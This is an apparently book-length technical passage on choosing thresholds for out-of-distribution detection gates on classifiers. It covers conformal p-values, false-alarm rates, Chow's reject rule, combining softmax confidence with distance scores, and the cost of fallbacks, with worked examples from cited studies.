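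Real detectors show milder versions of this. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on images of house numbers, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 89.90%. At the usual threshold, it accepted 50.92% of these images. A lower threshold, chosen with CIFAR-100 as example OOD data, cut this to 17.00% but raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 19.56%.

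Some benchmarks also choose a new threshold for each OOD dataset, such as the one that detects 95% of that dataset. A deployed system has to use one threshold for every input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold in advance, using ID data or OOD data kept out of the final test, and applying it to every test dataset.

### A cut-off from theory

If the embeddings of a class are Gaussian and the centroid and covariance are known exactly, the squared Mahalanobis distances to the centroid follow a chi-square distribution whose only parameter is the number of coordinates. The 95% quantile, the value that 95% of ID inputs stay below, is 5.99 for two coordinates, the threshold used in the previous section's cat-and-dog example. For 1,000 coordinates it is about 1,075.

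Setting the threshold at a chi-square quantile needs no extra data, but in many dimensions a small error in the estimated variance can greatly change the share of ID inputs flagged. With 1,000 coordinates, the cut-off is only 7.5% above the average squared distance. If the true variance is 10% larger than the estimate in every direction, all squared distances grow by 10% and the gate flags about 69% of ID inputs instead of 5%. Heavy tails, which some ImageNet models have, cause further errors. The chi-square quantile is more useful as a check on the Gaussian model than as a threshold for a real network.

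### A cut-off from held-out data

A safer method is to measure the distances of ID inputs held out from training and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind, set at a chosen quantile of the scores on a separate calibration set. The method does not assume any particular distribution.

A threshold set on the training examples would be too low, because their distances are smaller than those of new in-distribution (ID) inputs. Suppose a detector fits one centroid and a covariance matrix to 5,000 Gaussian embeddings of 512 numbers each. The squared distances of these embeddings average exactly 512, but those of new inputs from the same source average about 571. The difference arises because the centroid and covariance partly fit random variation specific to the training sample. A threshold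 that accepts 95% of the training examples would flag more than half of the new ID inputs. With 50,000 training examples, it would flag about 7%.

In a real network, neural collapse on the training data can widen this gap. The problem is more obvious with a nearest-neighbour detector, because every stored example is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn held-out distances into a test with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, fit the detector on one part of the ID data and calibrate it on the rest. With $n$ calibration distances $D_1, \dots, D_n$ and a new input at distance $D(x)$, the p-value is

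$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : D_i \ge D(x)\}}{n+1}$$

(They use scores that are small for outliers, so their inequality is reversed.) The gate flags the input if $p(x)$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the method flags an input if at most 49 calibration distances are as large as the input's own. This is equivalent to using the empirical quantile with the threshold at the 950th smallest distance, but it allows a short proof of the false-positive rate. If the new input is ID, its distance is one of 1,000 distances from the same source, and without ties it is equally likely to have any rank among them. It is flagged if it ranks among the 50 largest, which has a probability of 50/1,000, or 5%.

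The proof requires the calibration data and the new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this requirement. It is violated if, for example, the calibration photographs were taken in summer and the test photographs in winter, even if they show the same animals.

The number of calibration examples, $n$, limits how low the gate's false-alarm rate can usefully be set. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so with 99 examples a gate set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would never flag anything.

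The proof does not cover OOD inputs. A detector that ignored the image and returned a random number would satisfy the same guarantee and catch 5% of airplanes. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) draws the same distinction for a detector built on a generative model, where ID data are enough to set the false-alarm rate, and a poorer model misses more OOD inputs but raises no more false alarms.

Combining gates also weakens the guarantee on false alarms. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) sets each of three detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate. In one version, an input must pass all three, so the combination could flag up to 15% of in-distribution inputs.

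### Unlucky calibration sets

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. A developer has only one, and its false-alarm rate may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of this rate, with $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$, as

$$\text{false-alarm rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell)$$

With 999 examples and a target of 5%, about 95% of calibration sets give a rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. The spread is wider with less data. With 100 examples and a target of 10%, there is a real chance that the rate exceeds 15%. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol split some 530,000 images of house numbers into 53 calibration sets and found that the rates varied as the formula predicts (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, 2024).

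A slightly stricter cut-off protects against an unlucky draw of calibration examples. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for the p-value cut-off that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration examples, flagging inputs at $p \le 0.041$ instead of 0.05 keeps the rate at or below 5% with at least 90% probability. This small change seems worthwhile because the guarantee applies to the system actually in use.

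Novello and colleagues applied a related correction to AUROCs on OpenOOD. The correction, which gives 99% confidence that false alarms are not underestimated, lowered most scores by one to two points. For example, the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 86.72% to 85.49% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. Researchers often claim progress based on smaller differences, although the correction lowers competing scores by similar amounts.

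### Most alarms can be false

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 20%. The gate catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct.

Like the error rate among flagged inputs, this share depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are:

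| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

The gate is still useful in the middle row, since it reduces the share of OOD inputs among those the system acts on from 1% to about 0.2%. Whether that justifies 495 interruptions depends on how disruptive each one is. However, a person reviewing the alarms will find that six out of seven are false.

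If inputs arrive in batches, the developer can control the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once, sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that when the procedure is used with conformal p-values, on average at most a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs are false alarms.

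This procedure needs a lot of calibration data when OOD inputs are rare. With a batch of 10,000, a target of 10% and 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. With 9,999 examples, it can flag as few as ten. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops upper bounds on the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. These bounds hold for all thresholds at once, so an operator can look at the results before choosing one. Neither method suits a gate that must decide on each input as it arrives.

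### Many chances to be wrong

A robot or a monitoring system applies its gate again and again. If each step has a 1% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode of 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Most normal episodes would trigger the fallback at least once. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% per episode requires a rate of about 0.05% per step, and a conformal gate that strict needs nearly 2,000 calibration examples.

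Successive steps are rarely independent, because one video frame looks much like the next. Correlation does not change the average of one false alarm per 100 steps, but it concentrates the false alarms in fewer episodes. If each episode consists of ten independent scenes of ten identical frames, about 9.6% of episodes contain a false alarm, and those that do have about ten. If all 100 frames are identical, 1% of episodes contain false alarms, and every step in those episodes is a false alarm.

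The correlation between frames is hard to know, so calibrating on whole episodes is simpler. The developer records the largest distance in each of 999 normal episodes and sets the threshold at the 950th smallest of these maxima. At most 5% of new normal episodes then trigger an alarm, however strongly their frames are correlated, provided the episodes are exchangeable. Calibrating on single frames would be a mistake, because 1,000 frames from ten videos may carry little more information than ten examples.

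P-values computed from the same calibration set are also dependent, even when the inputs are independent, because an unlucky set makes all of them too small. This matters when a system combines p-values to decide whether a whole batch has shifted. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way to do this, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three test inputs for every calibration example and both sets are large. They also provide a correction.

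*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) studies repeated alarms in systems that compare batches of incoming data with a reference set. It simulates 30-day monitoring periods on census data with five common drift detectors and finds that false alarms persist under standard thresholds. Engineers may then develop alarm fatigue and start to ignore the alerts or switch them off.

### Do examples of threats help?

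All the thresholds so far come from ID data. A developer who can guess the likely threats could also collect examples of them and choose the threshold that best separates them from normal inputs. Dang, Delmas and colleagues tested whether this works in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), including when the actual threat differs from the one the developer expected.

Their monitors had to catch out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, those on which the classifier is wrong, whether or not they are OOD. They combined three image datasets, two networks and four scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, to get 24 monitors. Each monitor faced nine threats: three datasets with new classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. Every threat took a turn as the target, which gave 216 cases. In each case they chose the threshold on one of four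 sets of data:

- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the target threat
- ID images and examples of the other eight threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on different ID images and different examples of the target. To choose a threshold, they maximised either the F1 score or the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. Maximising the plain F1 score often gave useless thresholds, which rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments, so they rebalanced the data before calculating the score.

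Using examples of the target threat ranked best, but the benefit did not extend to unseen threats. Adding examples of the other eight threats to the ID images improved the results when the threshold was chosen to maximise F1 and worsened them when it was chosen to maximise the g-mean. When each strategy used its better measure, ID images alone scored higher on g-mean and the two strategies were statistically tied on F1. Dang and colleagues advise developers who don't know the threat to use only ID data and maximise the g-mean. This requires labels, because the ID images must include known classifier mistakes.

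One case shows how much can depend on the choice. The monitor is the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the target is the FGSM attack, and the g-mean sets the threshold:

| Data used to set the threshold | Errors rejected (%) | Correct predictions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ID only | 90.9 | 68.1 |
| ID and target threat | 87.9 | 71.3 |
| ID and eight other threats | 61.3 | 84.3 |

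The AUROC is 0.848 in every row. The other threats included strongly altered images that the network still classified correctly, and these raised the threshold so far that it missed many of the attacks. Dang and colleagues picked this case because it varied so much, so the typical effect is smaller. Their main results compare ranks and do not show the average gain or loss in performance.

They also did not test transfer within narrower groups of threats, such as from one kind of attack to another, which might work better. Even this may be unreliable, because a detector's performance can vary widely between similar kinds of input. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that tunes monitors for chosen kinds of OOD input, and it compares 19 monitors on a network trained on handwritten digits. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues had an AUROC of 100% on digits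 with inverted colours, 64% on digits with increased contrast and 62% on digits with added noise, although all three are simple changes to the same images.

### When the threshold drifts

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date if the ID inputs change, for example because a camera lens slowly gets dirty. Normal images then lie farther from the centroids, and false alarms become more common. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but it can also let through inputs that the gate should catch.

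*EcoDefender* (2025), a system that detects anomalies in the traffic of networked devices, can adjust its threshold without labels by using a sliding window of recent scores to aim for a fixed rate of alerts. This limits the number of alerts to review, but it can let more OOD inputs through when their share rises. If a system may flag only 5% of its inputs and 20% of the inputs are OOD, it accepts at least three quarters of the OOD inputs, however good the score is.

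Recalibrating only on accepted inputs makes the threshold too strict. If the system repeatedly sets the threshold to the 95th percentile of its latest accepted inputs, it rejects another 5% of the remaining ID inputs each time, and after ten rounds it accepts only about 60% of ID inputs. Sound recalibration needs a sample that includes flagged inputs, and someone has to check which of those are ID.

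*Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that a changing threshold can do better than any fixed one. In one example, adjusting the threshold cut drift alarms from 36 to 3 and raised the model's average accuracy from 48.64% to 58.31%. However, those alarms trigger model updates on a stream of data, so the result doesn't show that a changing threshold improves a gate on single inputs.

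### Learning the threshold from people

If people review the flagged inputs anyway, their answers can set the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, start from the observation that accepting 95% of ID inputs let through 60% to 96% of OOD inputs on OpenOOD. Their method limits this share directly, to 5% for example:

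1. At first, send every input to an expert, who labels it ID or OOD.
2. Use the labelled OOD inputs to estimate, for each possible threshold, what share of OOD inputs it would accept.
3. Add a safety margin that shrinks as the number of labelled OOD inputs grows.
4. Choose the threshold that accepts the most inputs while the estimate plus the margin stays below 5%.
5. From then on, send all flagged inputs to the expert, along with a random 20% of the accepted ones, and keep updating the threshold.

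The random checks in step 5 find OOD inputs that the gate missed. Each one found counts five times in the estimate to account for missed inputs that nobody checked.

This method guarantees a limit on missed OOD inputs, which a conformal test does not, but it needs examples of OOD inputs first. In simulations, finding a usable threshold took about 1,770 inputs when 20% of them were OOD and about 14,200 when 2.5% were. Both samples contained about 354 OOD inputs. If the method needed the same number when only one input in 1,000 was OOD, experts would have to label about 354,000 inputs before the system could accept any on its own.

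The limit on missed inputs also does not control false alarms, which stay frequent if the score separates ID from OOD inputs poorly. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) therefore also use the labels to retrain the score, with a small network that takes the classifier's embeddings as input. In two tests on CIFAR-10 that started from a logit-based score, retraining raised the share of accepted ID inputs by more than 40% while missed OOD inputs stayed below 5%. Their proof covers a more cautious version of the method, whereas the experiments used a smaller, hand-tuned margin.

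Both guarantees assume that the source of the OOD inputs doesn't change. When Yamada and colleagues switched from far-OOD to near-OOD inputs halfway through a run, the share of missed inputs rose above 5% until the system had collected enough new labels. Switching from near-OOD to far-OOD inputs caused no violation. Estimating from only the most recent OOD inputs shortens the period of excess misses, but having fewer examples requires a wider safety margin, so the gate sends more ID inputs to the experts. The first violations were also larger when the system retrained the score than when it only adjusted the threshold, because the retrained score was fitted to the old OOD inputs.

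## Using the score to switch behaviour

The right false-alarm rate depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so a rate of 5% may be far too high for one system and needlessly low for another. While an uncertainty estimate is good if its probabilities match what happens, a gate is good if it improves the outcomes of the whole system, including the fallback.

A score can be well calibrated but useless for gating, or useful for gating but poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of its inputs could attach an error probability of 5% to every prediction. These estimates would be right on average, but a gate couldn't use them to distinguish between inputs because they are all the same. Conversely, if every distance score is doubled, a map fitted to the original distances gives the wrong error probabilities, but a gate makes the same decisions as long as its threshold is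 doubled too.

### Chow's rule

Machines that read printed text already needed a way to handle unreliable inputs in the 1950s, because worn or noisy print made some characters illegible. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives an optimal rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

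In the simplest case, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and the fallback always costs $c$. If the most likely label has probability $p$, acting has an expected cost of $1-p$, so the system should act if

$$1-p < c$$

With a fallback cost of $c = 0.1$, the system acts only when the top probability is above 90%. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of fallbacks that have such a cost, ordering further medical tests and passing a caller to a customer representative. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so a fallback that costs 0.5 or more is never worth using.

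The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is suboptimal when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a classifier reports 95% for cats when 85% would be right, but its probabilities for dogs are accurate, the threshold for cats should be stricter.

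### Adding OOD inputs

Chow's rule takes for granted that one of the known labels is right. If the input may also be out-of-distribution, let $q$ be the probability that it is, and let $L$ be the loss from acting on an OOD input. The system should then act if

$$q\,L + (1-q)(1-p) < c$$

Suppose a classifier gives an input a top probability of 0.99, and the input has a 5% chance of being OOD. Let the loss be 1 for misclassifying an in-distribution input, $L$ for acting on an OOD input, and 0.1 for using the fallback. If $L = 1$, acting has an expected loss of about 0.06, so the system acts. If $L = 10$, the expected loss of acting is about 0.51, so the system uses the fallback. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, but the fallback becomes the better choice once $L$ exceeds about 1.8.

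Solving for $q$ gives the largest acceptable probability that the input is OOD:

$$q < \frac{c-(1-p)}{L-(1-p)}$$

For this input the limit is 9.1% if $L = 1$ and 0.9% if $L = 10$. With a top probability of 0.92 and $L = 10$, the limit falls to 0.2%, because doubt about the label accounts for most of the acceptable expected loss. Since the limit depends on the top probability, a gate with one distance threshold for all inputs is not optimal, even if distance measures $q$ perfectly.

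The probability $q$ depends on the share of all inputs that are OOD, $\pi$, and on how likely this particular input is under each source. If $p_O$ and $p_I$ are the densities of OOD and ID inputs, the rule becomes

$$(1-p) + (L-c)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)} < c$$

This rule is a special case of one that *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) proves optimal. The general rule allows the fallback to have different losses for ID and OOD inputs. Without OOD inputs, $\pi$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

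Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form for a system that can hand over only a limited share of its inputs. They also prove that in some cases no fixed threshold on softmax confidence reproduces the optimal decisions. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so a clear image of a cat and an image that probably belongs to none of those classes can get the same confidence.

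### Distance in place of the density ratio

The optimal rule uses the density ratio $p_O/p_I$, but a distance detector has information only about the ID density. It can still rank inputs optimally if OOD inputs are equally likely to land anywhere, because the ratio then rises as the ID density falls, which happens as an input moves away from the centroid.

For example, let ID embeddings follow a bell curve with variance 1 in one dimension, and let OOD embeddings be spread evenly from 20 below the centroid to 20 above it. If every input has a top probability of 0.99 and the fallback costs 0.1, these are the optimal thresholds:

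| Share of inputs that are OOD | Loss $L$ | Distance threshold | ID inputs handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.7 | 47% |

The last threshold hands over nearly half of the ID inputs. This is sensible here because the penalty is 0.1 for each handover and 10 for each OOD input accepted. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would be about 2.0 in every row, which is too strict in the first two rows and too lenient in the third.

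Distance fails if the OOD inputs gather in one place. Franc and colleagues construct an example with three overlapping classes, centred at −1, 1 and 3, and OOD inputs bunched around 3. A distance detector gives most of these OOD inputs very low scores because they lie near a class centre. The density ratio still flags them because OOD inputs are much more common than ID inputs around 3.

The best gate depends on where the OOD inputs will fall, which cannot be learned from ID data alone. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that an algorithm with only ID data cannot be guaranteed to come close to the optimal rule for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. For example, if the ID data are images of cats and dogs, the OOD inputs could be airplanes or foxes, and the best gate differs between the two.

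Their own method, POSCOD, therefore also uses an unlabelled recording of the inputs the system receives in use. It trains a second classifier to distinguish the recorded inputs from the training data and derives the density ratio from that classifier's output. If 20% of the recording is OOD and some kind of image is three times as common in the recording as in the training data, the ratio $g$ for that image satisfies $0.2g + 0.8 = 3$, so $g = 11$.

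The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but distance gates may still work well on the inputs a system meets in practice. Without that guarantee, a gate relies on an assumption about OOD inputs that developers cannot test with its training data. They can test it on a recording made before deployment, but only for the OOD inputs that appear in the recording.

### A perfect OOD detector

A gate on a classifier should prevent wrong predictions, so it should detect inputs the classifier gets wrong, called out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs, rather than OOD inputs. Replacing the classifier changes which inputs are OMS but not which are OOD.

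Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, introduced the term and measured how much the difference matters. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ID data and paired each with nine OOD datasets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks. They used two networks for each of the 27 pairs, which gave 54 cases. They then simulated a perfect detector using the known ID and OOD labels.

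When the OOD images belonged to new classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case. Every error it missed was on an ID image. It missed more errors when the OOD images had an altered appearance or came from attacks, and in those cases it also rejected many correct answers.

The size of the loss depends on the mix of inputs. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the classifier is wrong on 5% of the rest, it makes 100 errors on OOD inputs and 495 on ID inputs. A perfect OOD detector would prevent only 17% of these errors. But if each OOD input adds a loss of 10 and each ID error adds a loss of 1, the detector would prevent two thirds of the total loss.

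Under covariate shift, it is not even clear what a perfect detector should flag. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and recorded the accuracy of a 34-layer ResNet:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

If images at factor 2 count as OOD, a perfect detector rejects all of them, even though four out of five of the rejected predictions were right. If they count as ID, it accepts all of them, with an error rate three times that of the original images. Flagging individual errors avoids having to decide where OOD begins.

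They also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence, on both tasks, and the rankings differed. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for preventing errors.

Outside-the-Box draws the smallest box around the training embeddings of each class and rejects anything outside it. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and their embeddings often lay far from the others and made the boxes much larger. When Guérin and colleagues left out misclassified training images, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of justified rejections stayed at about 68%.

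This improvement is easy to make but small, and it was tested only on this monitor. A centroid detector should benefit less because 127 images barely change an average over 50,000, although very distant images can still inflate the covariance.

### Rulers in skin photographs

Judging a gate only by the errors it catches has a weakness, because a prediction can be right for a bad reason. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with these marks as OOD inputs. For each of the 478 marked images, they also made a copy in which pixels from elsewhere in the image covered the mark, to see whether the mark had changed the diagnosis.

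The next table gives AUROCs in percent for two tasks, separating OOD images from ID images and separating wrong diagnoses from right ones.

| OOD images | Network | OOD: softmax | OOD: Mahalanobis | Errors: softmax | Errors: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin with ruler | ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin with ruler | VGG-16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Annotated ultrasound | ResNet-18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
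| Annotated ultrasound | VGG-16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better at finding the marked images in every row, and softmax confidence was better at finding the errors. Among the other methods, scores from hidden layers were mostly better at finding OOD images, while scores from the output layer were mostly better at finding errors. The distance came from an early layer, where marks of this kind are easiest to detect, but Anthony and Kamnitsas report that distances from other layers were also worse than softmax confidence at finding errors.

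They then used each score as a gate for the VGG-16 networks, with a threshold that accepted 75% of the ID images. The softmax gate raised the accuracy of the accepted predictions but hardly changed the proportion of marked images. Of the marked images it accepted, a larger share than before gating were diagnosed correctly only because of the mark. These predictions count as successes in a test that measures only errors, but they could fail at a hospital that used rulers differently.

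The distance gate removed more of the marked images, but the remaining predictions could be less accurate than with no gate. Applying both gates in turn removed marked images and improved accuracy, but it would keep only about 56% of ID images (0.75 × 0.75) if the two scores were unrelated. The changes in accuracy are also uncertain, because only about 55 ultrasound images and 140 skin photographs were left for the ID tests.

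### Distance filters that raise accuracy

On everyday photographs, rejecting distant inputs can improve accuracy considerably. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) used one network to classify images and another, a DINOv2 vision transformer, to embed them. Their gate accepts a prediction if enough ImageNet training images lie within a chosen distance of the new image.

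They varied the share of images the gate accepted from 10% to 100%, measured accuracy on the accepted images, and scaled the average gain so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means every accepted prediction is right. The classifier in this table is DeiT-Base, a vision transformer. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for ImageNet's classes, and they used part of it to tune the gate. ObjectNet contains images of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

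| Test images | Accuracy without gate | Scaled gain | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 69.6% | 0.449 ± 0.077 | About 14 |
| ObjectNet | 26.9% | 0.214 ± 0.153 | About 16 |

The gain on ObjectNet varied widely between groups of classes, and on average the classifier was still wrong on most of the accepted images. The result for ImageNet-V2 is more convincing. A similar distance score could barely distinguish ImageNet-V2 images from the original ImageNet ones (an AUROC of 0.59), but distance still helped identify predictions to reject.

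This is nearly the reverse of the medical result, where distance was useful for detecting OOD images but not errors. One likely reason is that photographs unlike any in the training data tend to be harder to classify, whereas a ruler makes a skin photograph unusual without making the diagnosis much harder. The result also depends on the embedding. The scaled gain on ImageNet-V2 fell to 0.194 when MobileNet-V2, a small network, replaced DINOv2. Kazanskii and Kasianov compare their score with output-layer scores only on OOD detection, so it is unclear whether softmax confidence would have filtered the errors just as well.

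### Combining confidence and distance

There is good reason to use both softmax confidence and an OOD score in a gate that should catch both errors and OOD inputs. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) explains why replacing softmax confidence with an OOD score can make a gate worse. Some OOD scores separate in-distribution (ID) images from OOD images better mainly because they give misclassified ID images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This helps on an OOD benchmark, where all ID images should be accepted, but it makes the gate accept more errors.

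Their method, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), keeps the softmax confidence and adjusts it only when the embedding looks unusual. With their recommended settings, and with larger scores again meaning less acceptable, it computes

$$(1-p)\,\big(1+e^{\,k-3}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the softmax confidence, and $k$ is the number of standard deviations by which a second score, which measures familiarity, falls below its in-distribution average. The familiarity score is either the size of the embedding or its residual, the part that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The residual is similar to a distance.

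| Softmax confidence | $k$ | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 6 | 1.05 |
| 99.8% | 6 | 0.04 |

For an ordinary embedding the adjustment is tiny, so the gate ranks ID inputs almost exactly as softmax does. An unusual embedding raises the score twentyfold. But because SIRC multiplies the adjustment by $1-p$, the gate can miss an unusual embedding when the softmax confidence is close to 100%. For example, the input in the last row has the same confidence as the airplane in the cat-and-dog example, and its score is slightly more acceptable than that of an ordinary input with 95% confidence.

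The optimal rule adds the density ratio to $1-p$ instead, so high confidence cannot cancel it. *SCOD* makes the general point, proving that SIRC is suboptimal if both of its scores are ideal. In the paper's experiments, POSCOD did better than SIRC, but it used an unlabelled sample containing OOD inputs, whereas SIRC needs only ID data.

SIRC worked well with realistic scores. Xia and Bouganis trained a 50-layer ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on nine OOD datasets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified ID images. Softmax confidence alone accepted 43.3% of the OOD images on average, and using SIRC to combine it with the residual lowered this to 35.0%. The AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions fell by less than 0.2 points.

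The improvement was very uneven. On images of random noise, the share accepted fell from 56.8% to 11.0%, but on classes similar to the training classes it did not fall (59.7% and 60.0%). The residual alone was no better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 47.6%.

Franc and colleagues (2023) instead add two scores with an adjustable weight, such as softmax confidence and k-nearest-neighbour distance. In a test on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD, they required each gate to accept at least 80% of ID images and at most 21% of OOD images. The error rate on accepted ID images was 0.676% with softmax confidence alone, 0.665% with neighbour distance alone and 0.652% with both.

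These differences are too small to matter much in practice, and choosing the weight requires OOD examples. The paper's own results include exceptions to its claim that its combinations beat the other methods on all measures. For a classifier of handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD examples, a single score called ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.976 for the better combination.

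### When distance alone is a reasonable gate

In the cost rule, doubt about the label matters less as the loss from acting on an OOD input grows. In the extreme case, where only acting on an OOD input causes a loss, *SCOD* shows that the optimal gate uses the density ratio alone. A system whose worst errors are irreversible, such as a robot that could injure someone, may be close to this case.

There is also an argument for distance that needs no density ratio. Suppose a system knows the right action for each situation in its past experience, and that reusing this action in a new situation costs at most $K$ for each unit of distance between the two. At distance $d$ from the nearest known situation, acting then costs at most $Kd$, so acting is safe enough if

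$$d < \frac{c}{K}$$

If $c = 0.1$ and $K = 0.05$, the system acts when the distance is at most 2 and asks for help when it is greater. The rule works regardless of how common OOD inputs are or where they come from. Softmax confidence provides no comparable limit because it can rise without evidence as an input moves away from the training data.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell develop this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Their system cannot rely on ordinary trial and error, because a single mistake may be irreparable. Instead, it can ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer to similar situations. They show that, in general, such a system must either keep asking at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class simple enough to learn, the share of steps on which the system asks can shrink towards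 zero.

The argument supports the distance to single examples better than the distance to a centroid, because the centroid may be a point where nobody has observed the right action. It also holds only if situations that are close under the chosen distance call for similar actions. If an embedding puts a dog and a cat at the same point, no finite $K$ can account for the harm of confusing them.

It is also hard to collect enough examples to cover the situations a system may meet. If one feature is divided into ten intervals, ten examples can cover them all, but covering every combination of ten such features takes ten billion. A cautious system will therefore ask for help constantly unless its situations vary in only a few important ways. That might be true for a cleaning robot in one building, but probably not for a car on public roads.

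### What the fallback is worth

Handing an input to a fallback helps only if the fallback does better on it than the main system would. The two should be compared on flagged inputs, which are often the hardest. For example, a backup classifier may be right on 95% of ordinary images, but if it is right on only 40% of flagged images and the main classifier is right on 50% of them, switching to the backup lowers accuracy.

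The same holds for a fallback that gives good results but takes a lot of resources to run. The example gate again catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs among 10,000 and raises 495 false alarms. For the table, we ignore errors on ID inputs and assume that the fallback handles every flagged input correctly.

| Loss from acting on an OOD input | Cost of each handover | Loss avoided | Cost of 575 handovers | Net benefit |
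|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 800 | 57.5 | 742.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80 | 57.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 800 | 1,150 | −350 |

In the last row, the system would do better without the gate, even though the detector is as good as in the first row. If the fallback also failed on half of the OOD inputs at the full loss of 10, the benefit in the first row would fall to 342.5. Improving the fallback could then reduce the loss more than any improvement in the detector, because a better detector could catch at most 20 more OOD inputs.

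Assigning the same penalty to every handover is a simplification, because the penalty should rise with the number of alarms. A person who reviews 20 images a day may examine each one carefully, but at 500 a day the same person may approve most of them at a glance or leave urgent cases waiting. The threshold therefore has to take into account how many inputs the reviewers can handle.

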